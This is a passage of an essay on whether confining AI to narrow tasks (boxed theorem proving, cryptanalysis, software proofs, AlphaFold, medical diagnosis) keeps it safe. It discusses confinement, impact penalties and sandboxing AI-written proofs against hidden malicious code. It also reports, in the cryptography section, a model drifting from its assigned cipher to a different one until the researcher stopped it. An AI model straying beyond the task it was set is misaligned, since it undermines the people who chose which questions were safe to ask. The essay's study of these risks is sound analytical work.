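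Bob agrees that this "might actually work", but says it is now useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She says the box could take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob accepts that some fields would be decades ahead if they had always had such a box. But he says MIRI's work on AI would be ahead by a week or perhaps a month, because researchers there hardly ever know exactly which theorem they want.

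Arbital concludes that people tend to overestimate how much safer a restriction makes an AI. An AI restricted enough to be safe often has no obvious use. Arbital recommends that anyone who proposes a limited AI explain in detail how they would use it, since the details tend to show that the plan is either unsafe or useless.

But Bob may be too quick to call the box useless. One commenter pointed out that it is roughly equivalent to a good SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once. A school could use one to find out whether any timetable avoids putting a teacher in two rooms at once. To get the timetable itself, the school could represent each possible timetable as a string of 0s and 1s, ask whether any solution starts with a 1, and continue one digit at a time. A timetable of 500 digits would take about 500 questions.

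That would be valuable, but it restores some of what Alice gave up, because five hundred bits of output allow an AI much more influence than one bit does. Somebody also has to write down what makes a timetable acceptable, and the teachers will have their own views on the criteria.

### The Riemann hypothesis and two other problems

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code. Williams (2026) estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is more Lean code than people have ever written by hand.

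The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the next day and answered all four of Buzzard's questions in the proof's favour. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes another check, in which a second kernel found no errors in 1,484,729 declarations.

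Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe adding the formal statement to Mathlib more than a year before anyone had a proof. This helped because nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. Alice had wanted her theorems chosen in advance for much the same reason.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. The draft had no formal version, and Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

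In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment they focus far less than in the worst case. According to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and a Lean version the next day. The main new idea was an auxiliary differential equation. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room a needle needs to point in every direction, for any number of dimensions. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

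In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026) that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Nine experts is a lot to check one result, and OpenAI's October release covered 372 problems.

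### Specialised provers and general models

Ideally, Alice's box would contain an AI that can prove theorems and do nothing else. Some existing systems were built for proving theorems. According to a timeline published by Lean, Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and ByteDance's Seed Prover reached silver. Both used Lean. The Olympiad is a contest for school students, and its problems are hard but far easier than the Riemann hypothesis.

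The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from Claude, a general-purpose model that people also use to write code and run errands on their computers. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results of October 6 to an "internal frontier model" and doesn't say whether the model is general-purpose. But OpenAI measures the work in hours of ChatGPT Pro, plans to release the model to scientists, and mentions testing its frontier models on other sciences. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announces the local smoothing proof together with results in computer science and quantum physics. A system that could only write Lean proofs would have had trouble producing the physics results. The unit distance result is clearer, because OpenAI said in May that the proof came from a new general-purpose reasoning model, not from a system trained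 specifically for mathematics.

A general model may have done better partly because mathematicians write mostly in prose, and a hard proof can draw on a great deal of it. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that the argument for the Riemann hypothesis uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. This material is all mathematics, and using it doesn't seem to require an AI that can also send emails or understand office politics, so a narrow prover of the same strength may well be possible. Nobody has shown one yet, so for now theorem proving, the best example of a task with a small footprint, gives little support to confinement by narrow capability.

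Proving a theorem also gives little support to confinement by narrow aim, because the kernel checks the proof and not what the AI did while looking for it. Mathematicians take precautions for this reason. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at a 13-million-line AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he first put it in a sandbox, because code from an AI could in theory delete all his files. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked an inert copy of the Riemann proof so that any malicious code in the original could not reach their checks.

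None of this suggests that either proof contained anything harmful. The checker lets people use the proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. For many purposes that is more valuable than confinement, but it works only as long as people take nothing from the AI except the proof.

### Was Bob right?

Bob asked how a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would save the world, and his verdict stands if the task has to be pivotal in Yudkowsky's sense. The hypothesis says that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all have real part 1/2. In October, OpenAI published a weaker result, proved by its model, that none has a real part above 7/8. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) consider this result unprecedented in significance but rate its practicality as "none". It removes chance from some algorithms, but the versions that rely on chance are already fast.

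However, the existence claim only needs the task to be useful, and Alice does much better by that standard. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that OpenAI's October results cost an average of $100 to $1,000 each. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI says that it tried about 4,000 problems and fully solved 63 percent of the 372 covered by the results. That is only about 6 percent of the problems it tried, but still more than 230 open problems.

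Bob had dismissed Alice's mathematics as one more contribution to a big pool. That is a fair description of a single theorem, but it is less convincing when there are hundreds of contributions.

Ordinary mathematicians also benefit. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can now formally check their own papers, which almost nobody could do before. Hales notes that people spent about 20 work-years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, while Anthropic's model spent 11 days on Fermat's Last Theorem.

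A few theorems may matter outside mathematics. In the same October announcement as the local smoothing proof, OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve the hardest problems of the timetable kind. Hundreds of papers had assumed the conjecture, including some on computational biology and databases. 杨 notes that turning the result into faster software will take much more work.

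A theorem's value footprint grows, though, the more the theorem matters outside mathematics. A computer could also check a fast method for factoring large numbers, but that method would expose many private messages. "Prove the Riemann hypothesis" is therefore a much safer instruction than "prove whatever you can".

### Who chooses the theorem

Bob also argues that proving theorems is the easy part, and that most of the work at MIRI is thinking of them. He becomes more worried when Alice suggests that the AI could propose theorems too, because an AI that outlines a design for future AIs and proves something about it can influence what people build next.

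A proof checker can't detect that a theorem is misleading, because a misleading theorem can still be true. Suppose an AI proves that a certain design is safe whenever its users never give it contradictory instructions. The proof is valid, but users will soon give contradictory instructions, and the design will then be dangerous. People would have to notice the theorem's assumptions and which other theorems the AI could have offered.

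Established mathematics has less of this problem than MIRI did, because it has a large stock of questions that people have already chosen. The three 2026 problems date from 1859, 1946 and 1991. Google DeepMind keeps a catalogue of open conjectures written in Lean. An AI could work through such a list for a long time without proposing anything itself, although the remaining problems would presumably become less interesting.

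Even so, an AI with a fixed target has to make many choices. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late on. In Alice's box, such choices would be harmless because nobody would see the intermediate steps, only the final 0 or 1.

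Sometimes the AI also returns a different theorem from the one requested. In August, an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis failed but produced a new result about prime numbers, which Anthropic calls an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described it as a major advance, though not on the hypothesis itself. Claude offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Mathematicians often make discoveries this way, and it would be a pity to forbid it, but the people who asked Claude to work on the hypothesis had not chosen this result.

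### What the proofs are worth to mathematicians

Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true as well as whether it is. Torres quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects that extracting the ideas from the Riemann proof will take years. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

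Rubinstein has started a better one, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. His 265-page draft guide from November 22 reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but doesn't fully prove any of them.

This gives Bob a better argument than the one he made. Alice's box would have reported that the Riemann hypothesis is provable and then destroyed the verifier, so number theorists would have learned only one bit. To give them the understanding they want, the AI has to explain its ideas at length. People then have to judge for themselves which ideas are worth pursuing, and they lose much of the protection the single bit gave them.

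The proofs also affect people who did not ask for them. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, quotes Alpöge describing "a loss of a principal guiding light", though he also saw the dawn of something greater. Buzzard was working on his own formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when Anthropic completed one first. Xena's *FLT* (2026) congratulates the company and notes that its proof follows an older route than his.

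A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but people still have to decide who deserves credit for it. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that hours earlier the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described his own progress with Alpöge, which built on a programme that two other mathematicians had started. Harrison Dupré mentions the dispute over credit that followed.

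In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI but worry about calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They think a careful, coordinated effort could greatly expand mathematical discovery, but that a careless one would probably do lasting damage.

OpenAI has responded to some of these complaints. It now describes its AI-written manuscripts as "raw research data", and it asked outside experts to organise groups to study the October 26 results. It also plans to pay for workshops on major results by AI. These measures can spread credit and understanding more fairly, but they can't restore the chance to be the first to solve a problem.

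These harms are small compared with those of a badly run hospital, and they come mostly from how companies release proofs rather than from the theorems themselves. An AI that only proves theorems would not have to weigh these harms, because its owners could decide what to publish and when. In most of pure mathematics, proving a theorem therefore has a small value footprint and a reliable test of success, and plenty of people want the answer.

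## Finding weaknesses in cryptography and proving software secure

Breaking a code is as well defined a task as proving a theorem. An attack on an encryption method succeeds if it recovers the secret key, and anyone can test it by picking a random key and seeing whether the attack finds it. The task requires no judgement about what people value, but a working attack matters to everyone who has used the method to send something private.

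### A candidate called HAWK

When you visit your bank's website, your browser uses a digital signature to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. A large enough quantum computer would break most of the signature schemes now in use, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been collecting replacements. One candidate, HAWK, had survived two years of expert review.

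Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher, who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, set the company's model Claude Mythos Preview to work on HAWK. After 60 hours and about $100,000 in computing costs, the model had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For one small key size, the attack cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove much of HAWK's appeal.

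Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the flaw in June. According to The Hacker News (2026), it later thanked them for helping to verify the result. It also gave advance copies of the paper to the US government and industry companies. On July 28 it published the full paper with working code, and within a week the designers had withdrawn HAWK. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) argues that the review process worked as it should. No product used HAWK, so nobody else had to change anything.

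That was partly a matter of timing. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because engineers are already replacing the old methods and are still choosing some of the new ones. If Anthropic had given the model the same instruction ten years later, with HAWK built into every browser, those 60 hours of work would have caused an emergency.

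### Two weeks' notice

Anthropic's next results concerned lattices, the area of mathematics behind HAWK and two standards NIST has already adopted, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The main result is a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. The company shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of experts, on November 16 and published them on November 30.

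CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack does not come close to breaking either standard. Even against their smallest versions, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer, while the observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Anthropic had found no better attack that would run on ordinary computers against any mainstream lattice system, and some of its other results strengthened the case for a less efficient kind of lattice cryptography.

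Still, the panel expected the attack to improve. It recommended that organisations continue moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can support, and consider combining methods based on different mathematics. It also urged NIST to standardise more alternatives. On December 3, NIST (2026) announced that it remained confident in its standards and told organisations to speed up the move aggressively.

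### The weaknesses nobody would name

US officials announced on December 2 that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The officials saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to new methods.

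Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop similar attacks. They had planned to move their own systems to the new standards over several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

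Everyone else had to decide what to replace without knowing what was weak. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told people to assume that the problem affected anything using either of the two most common families of public-key cryptography (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). On the day the new advice came out, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared it with the NSA's standing recommendations and concluded that one widely used group of elliptic curves was probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

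Valsorda's inference may be wrong, but it shows why a warning is hard to separate from the secret behind it. A warning tells defenders what to replace, but attackers can read it too. A vaguer warning reveals less, but it leads people to replace things in a panic. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) fears something like the effort to fix the Y2K date bug without the years of planning and testing, and warns that a rushed change can take important systems down.

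The discoveries also changed who may do this research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let it see any significant finding first. According to one of the story's sources, some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work. The announcement also caused a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography.

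### Proving that a program won't crash

Similar skills can also make software safer. Programmers often test a program by fuzzing, which means feeding it enormous numbers of odd inputs and watching for a crash. This finds many bugs but can never show that none are left. There are about 10²⁴ possible ten-byte inputs, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need about 38 million years to try them all.

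A proof can cover every input at once. Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) how Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. The researchers automatically converted each existing fuzzing test into a formal statement, roughly that no input up to 64 megabytes will crash the program. Claude then had to prove the statement about the compiled program, in a language a proof checker could read. Smith notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) that this kind of assurance had long been too expensive for almost everyone.

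The new proofs are usually compared with the verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took people 20 person-years. This comparison understates the human work a little, because they proved that seL4 meets its specification, which is much more than proving that it doesn't crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists further limits on the new proofs. They cover only 239 entry points to the libraries, and they assume a simplified model of the processor and operating system. A program that has been proved not to crash can also still give wrong answers. Even so, nobody had done anything like this for so many ordinary libraries.

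Proving software secure seems to have a small and almost entirely good value footprint, since hardly anyone wants a file-reading library to crash, but the work can also help attackers. A proof attempt fails if the program has a bug, and the point where it fails can reveal the bug. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. At least one, in a library called libexpat, let certain inputs overflow the program's memory, a type of flaw that attackers often exploit. The same list would have been useful to an attacker before the fixes went out.

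### Where the footprint comes from

Suppose someone asks an AI whether any input makes a certain program write outside its own memory. A defender and an attacker would ask this in the same words. A proof that no such input exists protects everyone who uses the program, but an input that does this is a possible way to break in. Nobody knows which the AI will find until it has finished, so nobody can be sure of the task's footprint beforehand, even though the task is perfectly specified.

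Likewise, if Mythos Preview had spent 60 hours on the cryptographic scheme HAWK and found no weaknesses, people would have had a little more reason to trust it. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that confidence in a system should come from its ability to withstand this kind of scrutiny.

The computation itself changes almost nothing beyond using electricity, warming a data centre and producing a file. The footprint comes from what the file lets people do, which depends on things that aren't in the specification: who reads it first, how many people rely on the system it describes, and how quickly they can replace that system. The maintainers of one library can fix a bug and release a new version, but a flaw in the mathematics of a standard affects every product that uses it, and the makers of all those products have to act.

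An impact penalty would struggle here too. Armstrong and Levinstein's simplest way to make a low-impact AI useful exempts the contents of its message from the penalty, but here nearly all the impact comes from the message. If designers count the message's effects, they run into Armstrong's problem of two AIs that each discount their own impact because of the other. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses separately, so each could say, with some justice, that its own discovery made little difference.

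Somebody therefore has to decide which questions are worth asking and which answers to publish. These value judgements can be difficult even when the task itself involves none.

### Can people see it coming?

Defenders of the narrow-task reply can accept all of this. They need only some useful, well-specified tasks to have a small footprint, and never said that all of them do. People can pick out those tasks before an AI starts work. The AI doesn't have to know how breaking a code would affect a bank, as long as whoever sets the task has thought about it.

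This is a good reply, but it assumes that people can foresee the footprint well enough to choose. Their record in 2026 was mixed.

Several writers foresaw the general danger quite well. Anthropic's July post ended by asking how researchers should respond if a model found a weakness that attackers could use right away. In September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned that AI-powered mathematics might break public-key encryption. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) recalls the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's prediction that some of the AI companies' unpublished algorithms would break systems already in use. His prediction goes further than anything the companies have confirmed, but he was right to worry about this.

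But the warnings did not produce a settled plan. Anthropic had said in July that its question needed input from academia, government and industry. In December the companies were still consulting the government case by case, and Reuters couldn't find out whether the NSA's proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

A task that doesn't look like cryptography at all is a harder test. OpenAI's disproof of the exponential time hypothesis in October looked like pure theory, but by the end of November there were new attacks on structured lattices that used the result, as CIRG mentions in a footnote. The attacks are only slightly faster in theory than earlier ones, and the panel did not treat them as an emergency. Still, someone who had sorted OpenAI's problems into "pure mathematics" and "security" might well have misclassified this one.

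A cryptographer would probably have hesitated over it, though, since most encryption depends on some problem being hard to solve. The bugs found during the verification project were even easier to predict. Anthropic introduces that project by saying most software is riddled with bugs.

So people who ask the right expert seem able to foresee what kind of effects a task might have, but not which system it will affect or when. That may be enough to choose safe tasks. A cautious person could avoid every question that bears on how hard a problem is to compute, much as a conservative AI stays close to the burritos it has seen. This would rule out many harmless questions but leave plenty of pure mathematics. The crash proofs could also remain if the maintainers of each library received the bugs before anyone else.

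Choosing the question beforehand works only if the AI sticks to it. When another Anthropic researcher asked Mythos Preview for a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, the model first objected that there was nothing easy to find. Later the researcher had to tell it not to switch to a different cipher. The researcher noticed in this case, and the switch would probably have done no harm. But judging one question to be safe gives little assurance about the question an AI moves on to when the first proves too hard.

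Leaving a question unstudied can also do harm. If nobody had attacked HAWK, NIST might have adopted it with the flaw. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but distinguishes it from slowing discovery, because she doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical idea. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that American ones could not. One of the story's sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, an American company that declines to look for a weakness may gain its users only a few months before someone else finds it, and that person may not warn them.

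People also disagree about who should decide who sees such findings and when. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks the government is right to decide. Soghoian would rather have NIST speak for the government than the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, and wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to talk about what they learn. The narrow-task reply spares the AI this question by leaving it to people, who haven't settled it either.

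## Superhuman AI for medicine and biology only

The systems that proved theorems and found weaknesses in codes in 2026 were mostly general-purpose models given a narrow job. AlphaFold, a biology program from Google DeepMind, is a better example of narrow capability because it only predicts the shapes of proteins, which it does far better than any person could. It is less clear whether anyone could build a system like that for medicine as a whole. Microsoft says it is working towards one, and MIRI has described another way to try but advises against it.

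### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does in the body. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, the version that made the program famous in 2020, predicts it roughly like this:

1. A scientist enters the protein's sequence, the order of the amino acids along the chain.
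2. The software searches databases for related proteins, mostly from other species, and lines up their sequences.
3. A neural network looks for positions that tend to change together. If two amino acids are far apart on the chain but one rarely changes without the other, they probably touch when the protein folds.
4. A second part of the network turns these clues into a position in space for each atom. The program passes its answer through the network a few more times to refine it.
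5. The scientist gets the coordinates, with a score from 0 to 100 for how confident the program is about each part of the chain.

After AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape, the program ends. It doesn't choose the next protein, and it can't send a message or order laboratory equipment. Its training adjusted about 93 million numbers to bring predicted shapes closer to known ones, and didn't involve people, plans or off switches. An AI that wanted to be sure of its two strawberries might build a fortress around them, but AlphaFold can't do anything comparable for its proteins because it can only produce coordinates and confidence scores.

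Predicting protein shapes suited narrow AI unusually well. Biologists had spent decades adding the shapes they found to a public archive, which held about 170,000 by the time of AlphaFold 2. A protein's sequence and those of its relatives contain most of the information needed to predict its shape. Success is also easy to measure. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have given entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have found but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's median score was about 92 out of 100, and the organisers regarded around 90 as comparable to a laboratory result.

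People also wanted AlphaFold's predictions. DeepMind has released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Predicting protein structures is therefore a useful task that requires superhuman skill, leaves the AI almost no value judgements to make, and can be done by a system that can't do anything else. None of the earlier cases had all of these features.

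Google DeepMind's hurricane model, published in *Nature* in August 2026, is another example. It uses the recent state of the atmosphere to predict possible paths and strengths for each storm. AFP (2026) reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. An extra day is valuable to a town deciding whether to evacuate. The model has no part in that decision, and the US National Hurricane Center still issues the official forecast.

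Neither system does anyone's whole job. AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape, but someone still has to work out whether the protein matters in a disease, find a molecule that affects it, and learn over years of trials whether the molecule helps or harms patients. A later version also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs, which helps with finding the molecule but not much with the other steps.

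### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wants something broader. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) announced a team to build very capable AI that stays "within limits" and tends towards particular fields. He writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people could contain an AI that keeps making itself smarter. He argues that a series of systems that each specialise in one field "poses less severe alignment or containment challenges".

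This is the narrow-task reply, backed by a large company. But Suleyman doesn't explain why specialising makes a system easier to contain. The reason is obvious for AlphaFold, which can't operate outside its field. It is much less obvious for the first use he lists, an AI companion that helps everyone learn, get things done and cope with daily life, because that work would involve almost every part of human affairs.

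His main example is medical. Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) works through a case step by step, choosing what to ask and which tests to order, as a doctor must. Most medical AI models receive all the symptoms, laboratory results and scans at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe how it does this. A single language model plays five doctors:

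- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best tell the leading diagnoses apart.
- Dr. Challenger argues against the favourite and looks for evidence that doesn't fit.
- Dr. Stewardship proposes cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the tests have valid names and that the panel hasn't contradicted itself.

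After a debate, the panel asks the patient questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

### How it compared with doctors

To test the panel, Nori and colleagues turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interviews. The AI or the doctor starts with two or three sentences about a patient. A second AI, the Gatekeeper, has the full file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. At first, it answered "not available" when a test wasn't in the file, but people could tell from this that they were on the wrong track, so now it invents a plausible result. A third AI compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if the treatment would be largely the same.

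The researchers also recruited 21 doctors from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. The table gives their results alongside those of OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model, with and without the panel.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
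| o3 as a panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors averaged 20 percent on these cases and the best of them got 41 percent, so Suleyman was wrong to write that human doctors "max out at about 20%." He also wrote that they need many more expensive tests, but the version that scored 85 percent cost more than twice as much per case as the doctors did. The version with a budget is more impressive, because it was right four times as often as the doctors and cost about a fifth less.

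The doctors had other disadvantages in the comparison. All of them were generalists, who would normally refer such a patient to a specialist, and they weren't allowed to look anything up, because the published answers are online. A newer version of the study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), doctors got 36 percent right with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without, compared with 83 percent for MAI-DxO. On more typical emergency cases, doctors scored 47 percent and the system scored 80 percent. The doctors still worked alone, and nobody compared MAI-DxO with a team of specialists. All the patients were simulated, although Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

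### What is narrow about it

MAI-DxO's skill comes mostly from the general-purpose model inside it. o3 alone got 78.6 percent of the cases right. Running it as a panel with no budget limit added 3.3 percentage points, and the main benefit was fewer tests. Weaker models gained more from the panel. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that much of the improvement in the newer study came from stronger underlying models, with the best results from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

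Suleyman's leading example of a domain-specific superintelligence is therefore a general-purpose model prompted to play five doctors. The same model could also do tasks outside medicine.

The panel was confined in one respect, because in the study it could only ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis. If a hospital used it in the same way, a nurse or doctor would have to carry out every test, and could refuse. That is much better than giving the same model a login to the hospital's computers. But the protection comes from the hospital's procedures, and an administrator who found them slow could remove that protection in an afternoon without changing the model.

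Nori and colleagues count it as an advantage that a hospital can swap another company's model into the system. But a swap can change the system's general abilities while its medical role stays the same. Tests of how well the old model kept to that role may be weak evidence about the new one.

They also attribute MAI-DxO's success to the breadth of the model inside it, which is awkward for anyone who wants a narrow system, although most of that breadth is within medicine. Medicine is too large for one person to master, so doctors have to choose between knowing a little about many areas and a lot about a few. The best language models have both kinds of knowledge.

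### What Microsoft has built since

Microsoft's work in 2026 has combined medical projects with general-purpose ones. In June it announced a health model developed with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. The clinic is the first to use the model, so that the partners can test and refine it there, according to Euronews' *Microsoft and Mayo Clinic develop new ‘safe and trusted’ AI for health* (2026). Potter (2026), in *Mayo Clinic & Microsoft*, says the model is meant to support complex medical decisions using clinical data. After the *Science* results, Microsoft decided to bring its scattered health researchers together in Suleyman's division, according to 박 (2026) in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. Suleyman called the results an important step towards medical superintelligence.

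Meanwhile, Microsoft has been building its own large models. Its contract with OpenAI had barred it from researching artificial general intelligence and limited the size of the models it could train. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, report that Suleyman announced the new team after those limits ended, and that he wanted it to work at "the absolute frontier". By August 2026 Ali Farhadi was leading the team. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, describes his plan as building frontier models and tuning them for specific industries. The site that carries Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) also advertises a reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, partly by citing its results on a software engineering test.

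A company that builds a general model first and specialises it afterwards has to rely on the model's aims. Microsoft seems to recognise this. In September it published a draft code of conduct meant to guide the development of its models from 2027 and keep people in control, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, reports that the code forbids the models to resist being shut down or to hide their reasoning. These rules are sensible for a general-purpose model, but a narrow model such as AlphaFold doesn't need a rule against resisting shutdown.

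A company might also drift this way because, as Suleyman says, less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely. He thinks companies and governments will have to coordinate to prevent this. Christiano made much the same point about the bolder AI that passes up fewer good options. A hospital that can buy a general-purpose model with a medical score of 83 percent has little reason to wait for a purely medical one that scores 60.

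### An AI that has read only medicine

If tuning a general model leaves it general, developers could instead try to keep general knowledge out of the model from the start. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*, from September 2025, sketches how this might work in a scenario where one international project does all the world's frontier AI research, under no deadline and with orders to stop at the first sign of danger.

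1. A weak AI reads medical papers and translates the facts in them into a special-purpose language. It leaves out everything else.
2. The project trains a new AI on those facts alone. This AI never reads about human psychology, about computers or about a world outside medicine.
3. The project makes the new AI more capable little by little and gets what medical research it can from it.
4. At the first warning sign, of a kind that leading models were already showing in 2024, the project stops.

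The first step is necessary because papers contain much besides medicine, including references to the outside world, and the way people write reveals how they think.

MIRI thinks the new AI might produce cures for cancer and many diseases of ageing before any warning sign appeared. But it doesn't think the AI would remain purely medical however capable it became. "The facts in medicine are shadows cast by a larger world", it writes, and an AI that keeps getting better at explaining those facts will eventually start to reason about the world behind them. General intelligence also helps with some medical problems, so training an AI to be better and better at medicine will in the end make it smarter in general.

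For example, Nori and colleagues describe a patient who drank hand sanitiser while in hospital for alcohol withdrawal. Working alone, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, the patient admitted drinking it, and the total cost was $795. To think of that question, it helps to know the chemical fact that sanitiser contains alcohol, but also two facts from outside chemistry, that hospitals keep sanitiser within reach and that someone in withdrawal may be desperate enough to drink it.

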